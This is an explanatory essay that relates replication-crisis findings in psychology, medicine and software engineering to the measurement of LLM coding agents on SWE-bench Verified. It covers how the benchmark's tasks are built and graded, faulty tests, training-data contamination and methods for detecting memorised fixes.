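# Replication-crisis remedies and the evaluation of large language models on code benchmarks

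## What does an LLM evaluation on code measure, and what would it mean to repeat it?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. LLMs now write software as well as prose, and researchers and AI companies use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to measure how well LLMs code. The result is usually a single percentage. Researchers cite it in papers to support claims about which model or method works best, and companies report it when they release a new model.

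A percentage of this kind is an empirical finding, and other fields have learned to be wary of findings that nobody has repeated. During the replication crisis in psychology and medicine, researchers repeated published studies and could not reproduce many of the results. In response, researchers began to register their hypotheses and analysis plans publicly before they saw the data, and to share more of their data and code. Some journals began to accept articles before the results existed, and some teams ran every defensible analysis of a dataset instead of picking one. Whether the same habits would make LLM scores more trustworthy depends on what a score measures and what would count as repeating the measurement.

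### Models, scaffolds and agents

A developer trains a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts a very large body of text well. Much of that text, including public code, comes from the internet. To write text, the model gives every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one) a raw score. The program running the model divides these scores by a setting called the temperature, exponentiates them, and scales the results to add up to one. It then draws the next token at random with these probabilities.

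Suppose only two tokens are possible and their raw scores differ by 1. At a temperature of 1, the higher-scoring token has a 73% chance of being chosen. At 0.5 its chance rises to 88%, and at 2 it falls to 62%. At zero the program always chooses the higher-scoring token, which should produce the same text on every run. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) also lists hardware and prompt style as influences on the output, and notes that nobody has settled how much each contributes.

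Users can access closed models only through the developer's service, and the developer discloses neither the weights nor the training data. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, store them and run them for years, but developers often keep the training data private.

A model on its own only produces text. To fix a fault in a real program, it needs a scaffold, which is the software around the model that gives it tools, controls how much of the earlier work it is given as input, and controls when it stops. A model together with its scaffold is an agent, and most current code benchmarks test agents.

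### One task, from issue to score

SWE-bench is the best-documented benchmark of this sort. To build it, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) in 12 popular Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. They kept accepted changes that resolved a reported issue and modified the project's tests. They then ran those tests before and after each change and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

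Many SWE-bench tasks turned out to be unfair. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers screened 1,699 of them. Three developers reviewed each task, and a serious objection from any one of the three was enough to remove it. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks they reviewed. OpenAI and the benchmark's creators selected 500 of the remaining tasks to form SWE-bench Verified.

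One of the 500 is `django__django-11451`. Django is a Python framework for building websites, and 11451 is the number of the pull request that fixed the problem. Aymeric Augustin reported the problem in a ticket titled *ModelBackend.authenticate() shouldn't make a database query when username is None*. A Django site can offer several ways to log in. When a visitor uses one of the others, Django's standard login code may receive no username and no password. It then searches the database for a user without a name, who cannot exist, and runs the password hasher, a deliberately slow computation, for nothing. The ticket explains this and proposes a two-line fix: `if username is None or password is None: return`. The human-written fix, or gold patch, consists of those two lines.

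SWE-bench stores the ticket text, the exact state of the code just before the fix, the human fix (called the gold patch) and the tests. The agent receives only the ticket text and the old code. What it does next depends on the scaffold. In the set-up that the research group Epoch AI documents on its page *SWE-bench Verified*, the scaffold is a simple loop in which the model takes one action, such as running a command or editing a file, receives the output, and takes the next. Epoch AI cuts off network access and deletes the project's later history, because that history contains the human fix.

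*Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) describes an agent working on a neighbouring Django task, in which the code wrongly accepted usernames that end in a line break. The agent found the two places that held the faulty pattern and ran a quick test to confirm the fault. It corrected both and ran the 494 existing tests for Django's login system, all of which passed. At the end, an agent submits a patch, a file that lists the lines to add and remove.

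To grade the patch, the evaluator applies it to the old code and runs two sets of tests that the agent has not seen. The `FAIL_TO_PASS` tests fail on the old code and pass after the human fix. The `PASS_TO_PASS` tests, or regression tests, pass both before and after the human fix, and they check whether the patch has broken something else. A typical SWE-bench task has about fifty `PASS_TO_PASS` tests.

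Debian's *test_auth_backends.py*, a copy of the relevant test file from a later version of Django, shows how much such tests can catch even when the fix is two lines long. One test tries to log in with no credentials, then with only a username, then with only a password, and each time it requires zero database queries and zero runs of the hasher. An agent that took the ticket's title literally and checked only for a missing username would fail on the second case. An agent that deleted the hasher call to avoid the wasted hashing would fail a different test, because Django deliberately runs the hasher for unknown usernames so that the response time does not reveal which users exist. Another test would catch an agent that wrote the right two lines but put them before Django looks for a username under another label such as "email", a mistake that would lock out every user of a site that identifies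 people by email address.

The patch counts as a success only if every test in both sets passes, so a patch that fails one regression test scores the same as an empty file.

The benchmark score is the number of tasks solved divided by the total number of tasks. With 500 tasks, each one is worth 0.2 percentage points, so the rise in the best published score from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months meant about 30 more tasks solved. If the evaluator lets the agent try each task several times, the score usually reported is pass@1, the probability of solving a task in a single attempt, averaged over the tasks.

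The percentage is therefore only the share of these particular issues for which this agent, under these limits, produced a patch that passed these particular tests. The agent matters because in 2024 OpenAI found that GPT-4 scored from 2.7% to 28.3% on a smaller version of the benchmark, depending on the scaffold. For this reason SWE-bench publishes both a ranking of complete agents and a comparison in which every model runs in the same minimal scaffold. Even in that comparison, the older runs fixed the temperature at zero wherever the model allowed it, while the newer ones leave it unset.

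Passing the tests is also not quite the same as fixing the issue. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs. Reviewers found serious faults in the tests or the task description for 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. For example, a patch can pass one task, from the code-checking tool Pylint, only if it contains a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue text never mentions. Epoch AI had earlier put the share of faulty tasks at 5% to 10%, and it now labels the benchmark "Flawed". The best scores were around 80%, so a good part of the remaining 20% may have been impossible to solve.

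### Who writes the report

An evaluation report is any document that states how well a model or agent did on a test, and most scores reach the public in one of two forms. The first is the research paper. Its authors are usually academics, and referees for a journal or conference review it before publication and can reject it. Disclosure requirements vary by venue. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has a checklist that covers the experimental set-up and the statistics. Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025), a group of 22 researchers, wrote a fuller list for software engineering in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*. They want papers to report the model version and its configuration, the prompts, the design of the system around the model and logs of its runs, and to include an open model for comparison. They separate what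 authors "must" do from what they "should" do and add advice for referees, but even the "must" items are binding only where a journal or conference enforces them.

The company that built the model writes the release document, picks the benchmarks, runs the tests and publishes the scores alongside the product. No referee has to approve the document, and no journal or conference sets its contents, so the company decides how much to disclose about the tests. The set of tasks can differ slightly between releases. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489, because some tasks would not run reliably on their machines. Later Anthropic releases used all 500. The developer also decides when to stop reporting a benchmark. SWE-bench Verified was a standard item in release documents until February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting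 it and urged other developers to do the same.

Outside evaluators can supply some of the missing detail. Epoch AI publishes its prompt, its tools, its limits on run length, the 16 tasks it leaves out and a dated log of changes. According to the log, scores rose significantly when Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold and raised its limits in February 2026, although the models were the same.

### Three ways to repeat a study

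Researchers have used "reproduce" and "replicate" so loosely that the words can have opposite meanings in neighbouring fields. The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) acknowledges that the Center's own "reproducibility projects" collected new data, which most people would call replication. The Center settled on stricter terms for SCORE, a large programme on the credibility of social and behavioural science, and three SCORE papers published in *Nature* in April 2026 each address one term.

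A finding is reproducible if the same analysis of the same data gives the same result. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, treat this as the least a reader should be able to assume, and point to causes of failure such as coding mistakes and poor record keeping. A finding is robust if it holds under a different but justifiable analysis of the same data. Aczel and colleagues (2026) study this in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*. A finding is replicable if data independent of the original study give the same answer to the same question. Tyner and colleagues (2026) test this in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*.

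The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists, instead defines reproduction and replication by who does the work and whose artefacts (code, data and other materials) they use. Under ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), a result is "reproduced" when a different team obtains it with the original authors' artefacts, and "replicated" when a different team obtains it with artefacts that they developed completely independently. ACM used the two words the other way round until that year, so a "replicated" badge on an older paper means what "reproduced" means now.

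Suppose a team reports that an agent solved the Django task. To check reproducibility in the SCORE sense, another team applies the agent's saved patch to the same version of Django and runs the same tests, without running the model again. To check robustness, the team judges the same patch in another defensible way, for instance by asking an experienced Django developer whether it should be merged into the project. To check replicability, the team needs new data, so the agent has to attempt the task again and produce a new patch.

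How new the data should be depends on the claim. A second attempt at the same ticket fairly tests the claim that the agent can fix that one issue. If the claim is that the agent can fix issues in Python projects generally, tickets that nobody has used before are a better test. Tyner and colleagues make a similar point about studies of people. They argue that no replication is exact, and that anyone who calls a new study a replication is committed to the view that it tests the same claim as the old one. A change of scaffold is hard to classify because it alters a choice of method, as a robustness check does, but the evaluator can see its effect only by collecting new output.

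Closed models add a further difficulty, because the developer may have changed the model by the time a team reruns the original scripts on the Django task a year later. Angermeir and colleagues ran into this when they tried to repeat published studies that relied on OpenAI's models. ACM requires the same measuring system for reproduction and independent scripts for replication, and they had neither. They ended up using the two words interchangeably. The SCORE terms fit somewhat better, since a new run yields new data and can count as a replication, but only if the original claim was about the product in general. If the claim was about one version that the developer has since withdrawn, nobody can replicate it.

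Researchers use p-values, standard errors and statistical power to judge whether a second result agrees with the first. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect, and many fields call a value below 0.05 "statistically significant". The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value due to chance alone. For a score of 80% on 500 tasks, it is about 1.8 percentage points if one treats the tasks as a random sample from a larger pool. Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists.

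Contamination and non-determinism complicate any attempt to repeat scores on public code benchmarks. Contamination means that the benchmark's tasks or their solutions may be in the model's training data, in which case a high score partly reflects memory. Non-determinism means that the same model can produce different outputs from the same input and settings, so repeating a test can change the score.

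## What went wrong in psychology, medicine and software engineering?

Many findings in psychology and medicine failed when other teams repeated the studies, even though those researchers did not face contamination or non-determinism in a language model. In psychology, concern began in 2011, when Daryl Bem reported nine experiments that seemed to show that people can sense future events. Other teams failed to replicate the result. *International initiatives to enhance awareness and uptake of open research in psychology* recounts that many researchers blamed the freedom psychologists have in designing and analysing a study. Around the same time, Diederik Stapel, a social psychologist, admitted to fabricating data. But ordinary habits of analysis and publication can fill journals with false findings even if every researcher is honest.

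### How honest researchers get false results

When no real effect exists, a test at the 5% level still has a 5% chance of coming out significant. P-hacking means trying several analyses and reporting the one that gives the result the researcher wanted. Suppose a psychologist compares two groups and finds nothing. She can drop participants who look like outliers, test men and women separately, add a control variable, or recruit twenty more people and test again. Each step is defensible on its own, but each adds to the chance of a false positive.

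A single test avoids a false positive with probability 0.95, so k independent tests all avoid one with probability 0.95^k. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore 1 − 0.95^k, which is about 40% for ten tests and passes 50% at fourteen. Ten variants of one analysis carry less risk than ten separate experiments because analyses of the same data overlap, but five yes-or-no choices already allow 32 variants.

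The cost of recruiting human participants limits some of this searching. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, points out that another run of an experiment on an AI agent takes seconds and costs pennies. A researcher can therefore try far more set-ups without having to mention them in the published paper.

Researchers who hypothesise after the results are known, or HARK, change the hypothesis to fit the results and leave the analysis as it was. For example, a researcher compares twenty personality traits with exam marks, finds that one of them correlates, and writes an introduction that predicts exactly that trait. If none of the traits is really related to marks, twenty independent tests at the 5% significance level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false positive, but the reader sees only one successful prediction. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives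 on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, see the same habit in machine learning when researchers test various ideas on a benchmark and publish only the most promising. They also cite a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 67% admitted to selective reporting.

Publication bias means that positive results are more likely to be published than negative ones. If twenty teams test the same false idea, on average one gets a significant result and publishes it, and the other nineteen publish nothing. *Estimating statistical power, posterior probability and publication bias of psychological research* cites observations over five decades in which more than 90% of published psychology studies supported their authors' hypothesis. Without selection, a rate of 90% would require statistical power of about 90% or more and hypotheses that are almost always right.

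A study with too few participants has low power, so it usually misses a real effect, and when it does find one, it exaggerates the size. In a study of 50 people, a correlation (a measure of association that runs from −1 to 1) has to reach about 0.28 to be significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation is 0.10, any significant result in the right direction is at least 2.8 times the true value. Journals that publish mainly significant results will therefore exaggerate most of the effects they report.

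Medicine also has a problem with switched outcomes. A clinical trial usually measures several things, such as deaths, hospital stays and scores on a symptom scale, and its plan names one as the primary outcome. If the drug does not improve that outcome, the researchers can build the article around another that happened to improve. In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, the epidemiologist John Ioannidis (2005) wrote that there was strong evidence of such selective reporting even in randomised trials. He added that publishing every trial would not solve the problem, because researchers also choose which results to report within each article. He expected findings to be more reliable where everyone agrees on the outcome, as with death, and where the methods of analysis are standard. As an example of the opposite, he gave artificial intelligence, where methods were still experimental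 and only the "best" results were reported.

### What share of positive findings is true?

Ioannidis put these causes into a formula for the probability that a positive finding is true, which he called the positive predictive value, or PPV:

PPV = (1 − β)R / (R − βR + α)

R is the ratio of true to false hypotheses among those a field tests. The term 1 − β is the statistical power, and α is the significance threshold, usually 0.05.

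Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses and one in ten is true, so R is 100/900. At 80% power, they detect 80 of the 100 true effects. They also get 45 false positives, which is 5% of the 900 false hypotheses. Of the 125 positive findings, 80 are true, or 64%. At 20% power, they detect only 20 true effects and still get 45 false positives, so the share of positive findings that are true falls to 31%.

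Nobody in this example has p-hacked, and only 12.5% of the tests at 80% power come out positive. In journals the figure is about 90%. Ioannidis represented the gap with a bias term, u, which is the proportion of analyses that should have been negative but are reported as positive. If u is 10%, the researchers in the example add 2 true findings and about 86 false ones at 80% power, and the share of positive results that are true drops from 64% to 39%. At 20% power it drops from 31% to 18%.

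Competition between teams has a similar effect. If ten teams test each of the 1,000 hypotheses and a single positive result is enough to publish, the multiple-tries calculation applies to every false hypothesis. About 361 of the 900 false hypotheses then produce at least one false positive, and only about 22% of the hypotheses with a positive result are true, even with 80% power and no bias.

The formula is sound, but the title's claim about "most" findings depends on the values that go into it. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agreed that more claims are false than many people suspect. But they called the proof partly circular, because in Ioannidis's model even a meta-analysis, which pools many studies, can provide only modest evidence. Ioannidis (2007) denied this in his reply and pointed to the wide range of his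 estimates for the share of findings that are true, from 0.1% for some kinds of research to 85% for a large, well-run trial. He maintained that this share is probably below half for most research that is neither randomised nor large, even without bias. Since R and u are guesses, the argument could not settle how many published findings are false, and other researchers set out to measure it.

### What happened when teams repeated published studies

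The Open Science Collaboration, a group of 270 researchers, repeated 100 psychology studies from articles that three leading journals had published in 2008, and published the results in 2015. According to *Examining reproducibility in psychology*, the teams tried to reproduce the key effect of each article's final study, and asked the original authors for materials and comments on the plan. Fabry and Fischer (2015) report in *Replication* that 97% of the original studies had significant results, compared with 36% of the replications, and that the effects in the replications were about half as large as in the originals.

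Low power in the replications cannot explain this. *Changes in methodological study characteristics in psychology between 2010-2021* gives their average power as 92%, so about 89 of the 100 replications should have been significant if all the original effects had been real and as large as reported. The same article gives a success rate of 36% to 68%, depending on how success is defined.

In cancer research, the first warnings came from drug companies, which test published findings before investing in them. In 2012, scientists at Amgen reported that they had confirmed the findings of only 6 of 53 "landmark" papers, or 11%. They had picked papers that described something completely new, so the figure probably understates the reliability of the average paper. Rodgers and Collings (2021), in *What have we learned?*, recall that researchers at Bayer had reported similar trouble.

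The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology then tried to repeat such work in public. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes a plan to repeat 193 experiments from 53 high-impact papers. The team completed 50 experiments from 23 papers. One obstacle was that the data needed to calculate effect sizes were publicly accessible for only 4 of the 193 experiments. According to *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021), the completed experiments covered 158 separate effects, 136 of which the original papers had reported as positive.

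Kane and Kimmelman (2021), in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, compare laboratory research to a diagnostic machine that picks treatments for clinical trials. They think the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology suggests that this research puts forward many findings that other laboratories cannot reproduce. They add that its other error rates remain unmeasured, including how often it rejects treatments that work.

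The largest recent measurement comes from the SCORE programme, which also tested reproducibility and robustness. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. Reviewers checked each replication plan in advance, and the median power to detect the original effect was 99.6%. The replications gave a significant result in the original direction for 49.3% of the papers, no significant effect for 40.4%, and a significant effect in the opposite direction for 9.7%. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications, so a typical effect accounted for about 1% of the variation (the correlation squared) instead of 6%.

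Tyner and colleagues also scored the same replications with 13 different definitions of success, and the rates ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The strictest definition requires the original effect to lie inside the replication's confidence interval, the range of values that fit the new data reasonably well. A replication can fail this test if its effect is smaller or larger than the original. The most lenient definition asks whether the old and new data combined give a significant result, which makes success more likely because the old data were already positive. "Half of the findings replicate" is therefore a fair summary of the significance tests, but readers can infer little from it about how accurate the original estimates were.

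### Changed conditions and regression to the mean

A failed replication does not prove the original finding wrong. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Reproducibility Project* recounts that, after the 2015 results, the American Psychological Association and others stressed that unnoticed differences between the original studies and their replications might have changed the outcome. SCORE's researchers faced this problem when they planned their work. If a 2009 study of American voters used Barack Obama as its example of a president, a team repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on which feature of the original mattered, and the team can misjudge that.

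Changed conditions probably explain some failed replications, but they fit the data poorly as a general explanation. Random changes in conditions should strengthen effects about as often as they weaken them, yet in SCORE the effect shrank for 80% of the papers where the researchers could compare effect sizes. The original authors may have chosen the conditions that suited their effect best, but then the effect is narrower than their articles claimed.

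Regression to the mean is a better explanation for the shrinking. Results that reach statistical significance often do so partly by luck, and the luck does not carry over to a replication. Tyner and colleagues expected some shrinking because they selected only positive claims. To see how much this selection mattered, they listed every result in a subsample of 200 papers and estimated that 89.6% were significant. Choosing only positive claims therefore excluded about a tenth of the reported results, which is probably too little to explain why the median correlation fell by more than half. Most of the selection must have happened earlier, when authors decided what to write up and journals decided what to publish. In that case, regression to the mean is largely a result of publication bias and low power rather than an alternative explanation.

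### Programming languages and bugs

Software engineering had a dispute of this kind before LLM evaluation became common. In 2014 Baishakhi Ray and colleagues published a study of 729 GitHub projects in 17 programming languages. They counted how many commits (saved changes to the code) fixed bugs, adjusted for each project's age, size, activity and number of developers, and found that 11 languages had significantly more or fewer bug fixes than average. The results appeared to support a popular belief that functional languages, which build programs from mathematical functions, lead to fewer errors. A leading computing magazine reprinted the study in 2017.

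Berger, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2019), in *On the Impact of Programming Languages on Code Quality*, first reran the original analysis. They largely confirmed the result for individual languages, but could not repeat two of the study's four parts because code was missing and some of the data did not match. They then found basic errors in the data. The TypeScript records began in 2003, years before the language existed, because some translation files also end in ".ts". Eighteen of the projects were related to bitcoin and shared some of their history, so the same bugs counted more than once.

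The original team identified bug fixes by searching commit messages for words such as "error" and "fix", which also matched a message about "infix operators". Berger and colleagues asked ten professional developers to review 400 commits, three per commit, and estimated that 36% of the supposed bug fixes were something else. They also pointed out that the original study had tested 16 languages without correcting for multiple tests. By the multiple-tries formula, 16 independent tests at the 5% level have a 56% chance of at least one false positive. After they cleaned the data and allowed for labelling errors and multiple tests, 4 of the 11 languages remained significant.

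Ray, Devanbu and Filkov (2019), in *Rebuttal to Berger et al., TOPLAS 2019*, replied that the reanalysis had mostly confirmed their work. They had corrected the TypeScript error for the 2017 version, and both versions had warned that the effects were small. They objected that the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, was far too strict. With a milder correction that limits the expected share of false positives, 7 of the 9 languages that were significant in the 2017 version stayed significant. They also re-examined 12 of the commits that the developers had rejected as bug fixes, and judged 10 to be real bug fixes.

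Berger, Maj and colleagues (2019) replied in *FSE/CACM Rebuttal²* that the four surviving languages form no pattern. C++ had more bug fixes than average, and Clojure, Haskell and Ruby had fewer, but those three have little in common. They also showed that the 2017 figures were almost identical to those of 2014 apart from the TypeScript correction.

The number of statistically significant languages therefore ranges from four to seven, depending on defensible choices about corrections and labels. Language has little practical importance either way. Even in the original analysis, it accounted for less than 1% of the variation in bug fixes, and Berger and colleagues' predictions for new projects in C++ and Clojure, the two extremes, overlapped substantially. Despite the original paper's warnings, 26 of the 30 citations that discussed the results described them as cause and effect.

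### High scores on the wrong test

Some researchers train machine-learning models to find security flaws in code and compare the models on benchmarks. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) surveyed 81 papers on this from leading journals and conferences between 2020 and 2024. In 88% of the papers, the model received a single function (a short named block of code) and had to decide whether it contained a flaw.

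Often nobody could tell from the function alone whether it has a flaw. One example in the benchmarks divides a number by an input called `num_splits`, and the program crashes if that input is zero. This is a flaw only if the rest of the program ever passes a zero, but the model is given only the function.

To find out how common this is, two security researchers spent more than 150 hours examining 300 functions that three popular benchmarks labelled as vulnerable. Only 151 contained a flaw, and confirming each flaw required information from outside the function. They then examined 90 functions labelled as safe, and for 82 they could describe a surrounding program that would make the function vulnerable.

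Published models nevertheless scored well, so Risse and colleagues tested whether a model could do so without understanding any code. They trained a simple classifier that received only a count of the words in each function. Training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable with the share of vulnerable functions that the model flags, and equals 1 for a perfect model. The classifier scored 0.86 on the BigVul benchmark, compared with 0.96 for the best published model, and 0.62 on the Devign benchmark, compared with 0.68.

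This does not prove that the published models also rely on word patterns, and on the third benchmark, DiverseVul, the word counter scored only 0.11 against 0.48. But Risse and Böhme had earlier found that leading models could barely distinguish a faulty function from its repaired version, which is hard to explain if those models recognise flaws.

Repeating these experiments would not have exposed the problem, because another team could train the same model on BigVul and obtain the same high score. Tyner and colleagues similarly warn that, in studies of people, an original study and its replication can share a faulty measure and agree on a wrong interpretation. The strongest remedy Risse and colleagues propose is to require a test case that exploits the flaw in the real program, so that the evaluator can run it and see whether the attack works.

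## What does contamination do to a benchmark score?

A model that has seen a benchmark's answers scores too high every time anyone tests it. The size of the error depends on how many of the tasks it has seen and how many of those it would have solved anyway. For closed models, outsiders have to estimate both numbers without access to the training data, and every method they can use can give wrong estimates.

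### How an answer reaches the model

Benchmark answers reach a model most directly through its training data. Developers train models on copies of public code, and they prefer recent copies so that the model knows current versions of popular software. A recent copy of Django already contains the fixes for old Django issues, unless somebody has since rewritten that part of the code. In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) looked for these fixes in The Stack v2, a very large public collection of training code that runs to September 2023. They found all 12 projects behind SWE-bench Verified and 78.9% of the benchmark's gold patches.

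The answer can also be in the issue text given to the agent, as it is for `django__django-11451`. *Cross-Context Verification* (Song, 2026) cites an earlier manual screening of SWE-bench that found the solution in the issue text or comments for 32.67% of successful patches. A pass on such a task shows only that the agent can carry out a suggestion, though this is not strictly contamination, since the model need not have seen the solution in training.

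A model may also know a project so well that it can guess what the tests require. In the task `django__django-14725`, the tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the issue text does not ask for. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that such a parameter was perhaps added around Django 4.1, which matches Django's release notes. An experienced Django developer might know this too, so it is hard to call general knowledge of a project cheating. In this task, though, that knowledge revealed a requirement the agent was not supposed to know.

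### How much the score rises

Let c be the share of tasks that are contaminated, q the rate at which the model solves them, and p the rate at which it would solve them honestly. If the honest rate on the other tasks is also p, then

score = (1 − c)p + cq = p + c(q − p)

The score is therefore too high by c(q − p). Suppose a model has seen 20% of the tasks (c) and solves 90% of those (q), but would solve only 50% of any group of tasks it hadn't seen (p). Its score is 0.5 + 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.5), or 58% instead of 50%. Repeating the test a hundred times doesn't remove this error, because the average converges on 58%.

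Contamination raises a model's chance of solving a task by a small amount if the task is easy for the model and by a large amount if it is hard. If a model has seen 200 of 500 tasks but would solve 95% of them anyway, memory can add at most 2 percentage points to its score. If it has seen only 20 tasks but could not have solved any of them otherwise, memory can add 4 points.

Contamination can also reverse a ranking. The model in the example would solve 50% of the problems without contamination, but it would rank above an uncontaminated model that solves 55%.

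### Why repeating the test does not help

A psychology finding that is large by chance tends to shrink when another team collects new data. A contaminated score does not shrink when another team tests the same model on the same tasks, because the model has still seen the answers. Preregistration, larger samples and stricter significance thresholds guard against chance findings, so they would not change the 58%. A replication would expose the error only if it used tasks that the model had not seen.

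Medicine has a similar problem with blinding. In a blinded trial, neither the patients nor the doctors who assess them know who is taking the drug. If the drug causes a dry mouth, many patients can work out that they are taking it, and patients who expect to improve tend to report fewer symptoms. A larger trial measures the same exaggerated effect more precisely, and a second trial repeats the exaggeration because the drug still causes a dry mouth.

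When a model produces the gold patch, it may have memorised the fix, or the fix may be obvious. The same ambiguity arises in clinical trials when researchers ask patients at the end to guess which treatment they received. A correct guess may mean that the blinding failed, or that the patient got better and assumed it was because of the drug.

Train-test leakage is a closer analogue of contamination. Scientists who use machine learning normally train a model on one part of a dataset and test it on the rest. Leakage means that information about the test part gets into the training part, which makes the model look better than it is. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) collects reviews of this error from many fields. A review in software engineering found errors in 11 of 58 papers, and one in radiology found them in all 62. The scientists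 who made these errors had both parts of the data, so they could separate them properly and run the analysis again, but someone who tests a closed model has only the test part.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In OpenAI's February 2026 audit, at least six experienced software engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks, and another team checked every problem they reported. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. This figure is not an estimate for the whole benchmark, because OpenAI had picked tasks that its model o3 often failed, and unfair tests are one reason a model fails.

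In about 49 of the 82 or so faulty tasks, a fix passes the tests only if it is written in one particular way. In about 26, the tests check for something that the task description leaves out. For example, the human fix for `sympy__sympy-18199`, a task from a mathematics library, solved three issues, and the tests cover all three, but the agent receives the text of only one. The remaining 7 or so have other faults.

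Faulty tests lower an uncontaminated model's score and contamination raises a contaminated model's score, but the two errors do not simply cancel out. On a task with unstated requirements, a model that works only from the issue text will almost always fail, so p is close to zero. A model that has memorized the human fix can meet the requirements anyway, so q may be close to one. Each such task can therefore add almost its full weight to the contaminated model's score.

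OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. If GPT-5.2 solved all 31 from memory, contamination added 6.2 percentage points to its score. The best published score had risen by about 30 tasks in the preceding six months, so contamination on this scale could account for the whole rise. OpenAI did not show that it does, and GPT-5.2 may have guessed some of the tasks' unstated requirements rather than remembered them.

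To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 was given the gold patch and the tests, and could vary its questions over 15 turns. Another model judged how much each answer revealed, and the strongest cases were checked further to make sure that GPT-5 had not given away the solution.

All three models reproduced details of some tasks. GPT-5.2 wrote the two-line fix for `django__django-11451` when given only the task's identifier and part of the ticket's title. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function changed by a fix to the astronomy library Astropy, and quoted a comment from the code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash produced the corrected pattern for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change from the identifier `django__django-11099` alone.

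These examples show that the models had seen some of the material. OpenAI did not report how many tasks produced such answers, so the audit gives no estimate of c. The company recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, a newer benchmark where its questioning produced fewer and weaker signs of recall.

### Measuring what a model can recall

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, measured how much models recall of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In their test, the model starts with a task's identifier and a few general statements from the issue, and cannot see the code, the fix or the tests. Human experts reveal the rest of the issue piece by piece. After each round, they check whether the model has produced details it has not yet been given, such as the name of the affected file, the logic of the repair, or lines from the patch or tests. Every model tested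 showed clear evidence of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled parts of the patch or tests on more than 18%.

The 65% probably includes some correct guesses. A model that knows Django can infer from a complaint about usernames which file probably contains the bug, and a clear bug report often suggests the fix. The 18% is stronger evidence of contamination, because exact lines are harder to guess. Running the same test on issues newer than the models would show how often guessing succeeds. The test can also miss contamination, since a model may have memorised a fix that none of the questions reveals.

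Song instead tests for memorisation by giving a model the same task repeatedly. A model that has memorised a fix should write the same patch every time, while one that works out the fix should write varying patches, even at a temperature of zero. Song gave Claude Opus 4.6 nine tasks from SWE-bench Verified, five times each, in separate sessions with no shared history. On each of `django__django-11451` and `django__django-11099`, the model wrote five identical patches, taking about five seconds per patch and doing no analysis. On six other tasks, it began by analysing the problem, and its patches varied.

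Identical patches may only mean that a task is easy. The ticket for `django__django-11451` states the fix, so a model could copy it five times without having memorized it. Song's control tasks do not rule this out, because Song chose tasks that fewer than half of the agents on public leaderboards had solved. A fair comparison would need easy tasks that the model cannot have seen.

Song also reports a perfect separation between contaminated and uncontaminated tasks, with a p-value of about 0.012. But Song changed the labels of two tasks after seeing the results. Song moved one suspected case of contamination to the uncontaminated group because its patches varied, and moved another task the opposite way because its patches were nearly identical. The groups therefore differ partly because Song used the outcome to define them.

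Evaluators can also compare an agent's successful patches with the gold patches. Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) did this in *SWE Atlas* for a benchmark that includes 70 refactoring tasks, in which the agent reorganises code without changing what it does, and 90 test-writing tasks. They divided the number of added lines that the two patches share by the number of distinct lines in either. On refactoring, this ratio averaged 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. On test writing, it averaged about 0.1.

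Raghavendra and colleagues saw no sign of verbatim copying, but they acknowledge that this does not rule out contamination. They describe the refactoring figures as a third to a half of the lines in common, which understates the overlap. The measure divides the number of shared lines by the number of distinct lines across both patches, so two patches that add 100 lines each and share 67 of them score 67/133, or 0.50. A value of 0.51 therefore means that about two thirds of the lines match.

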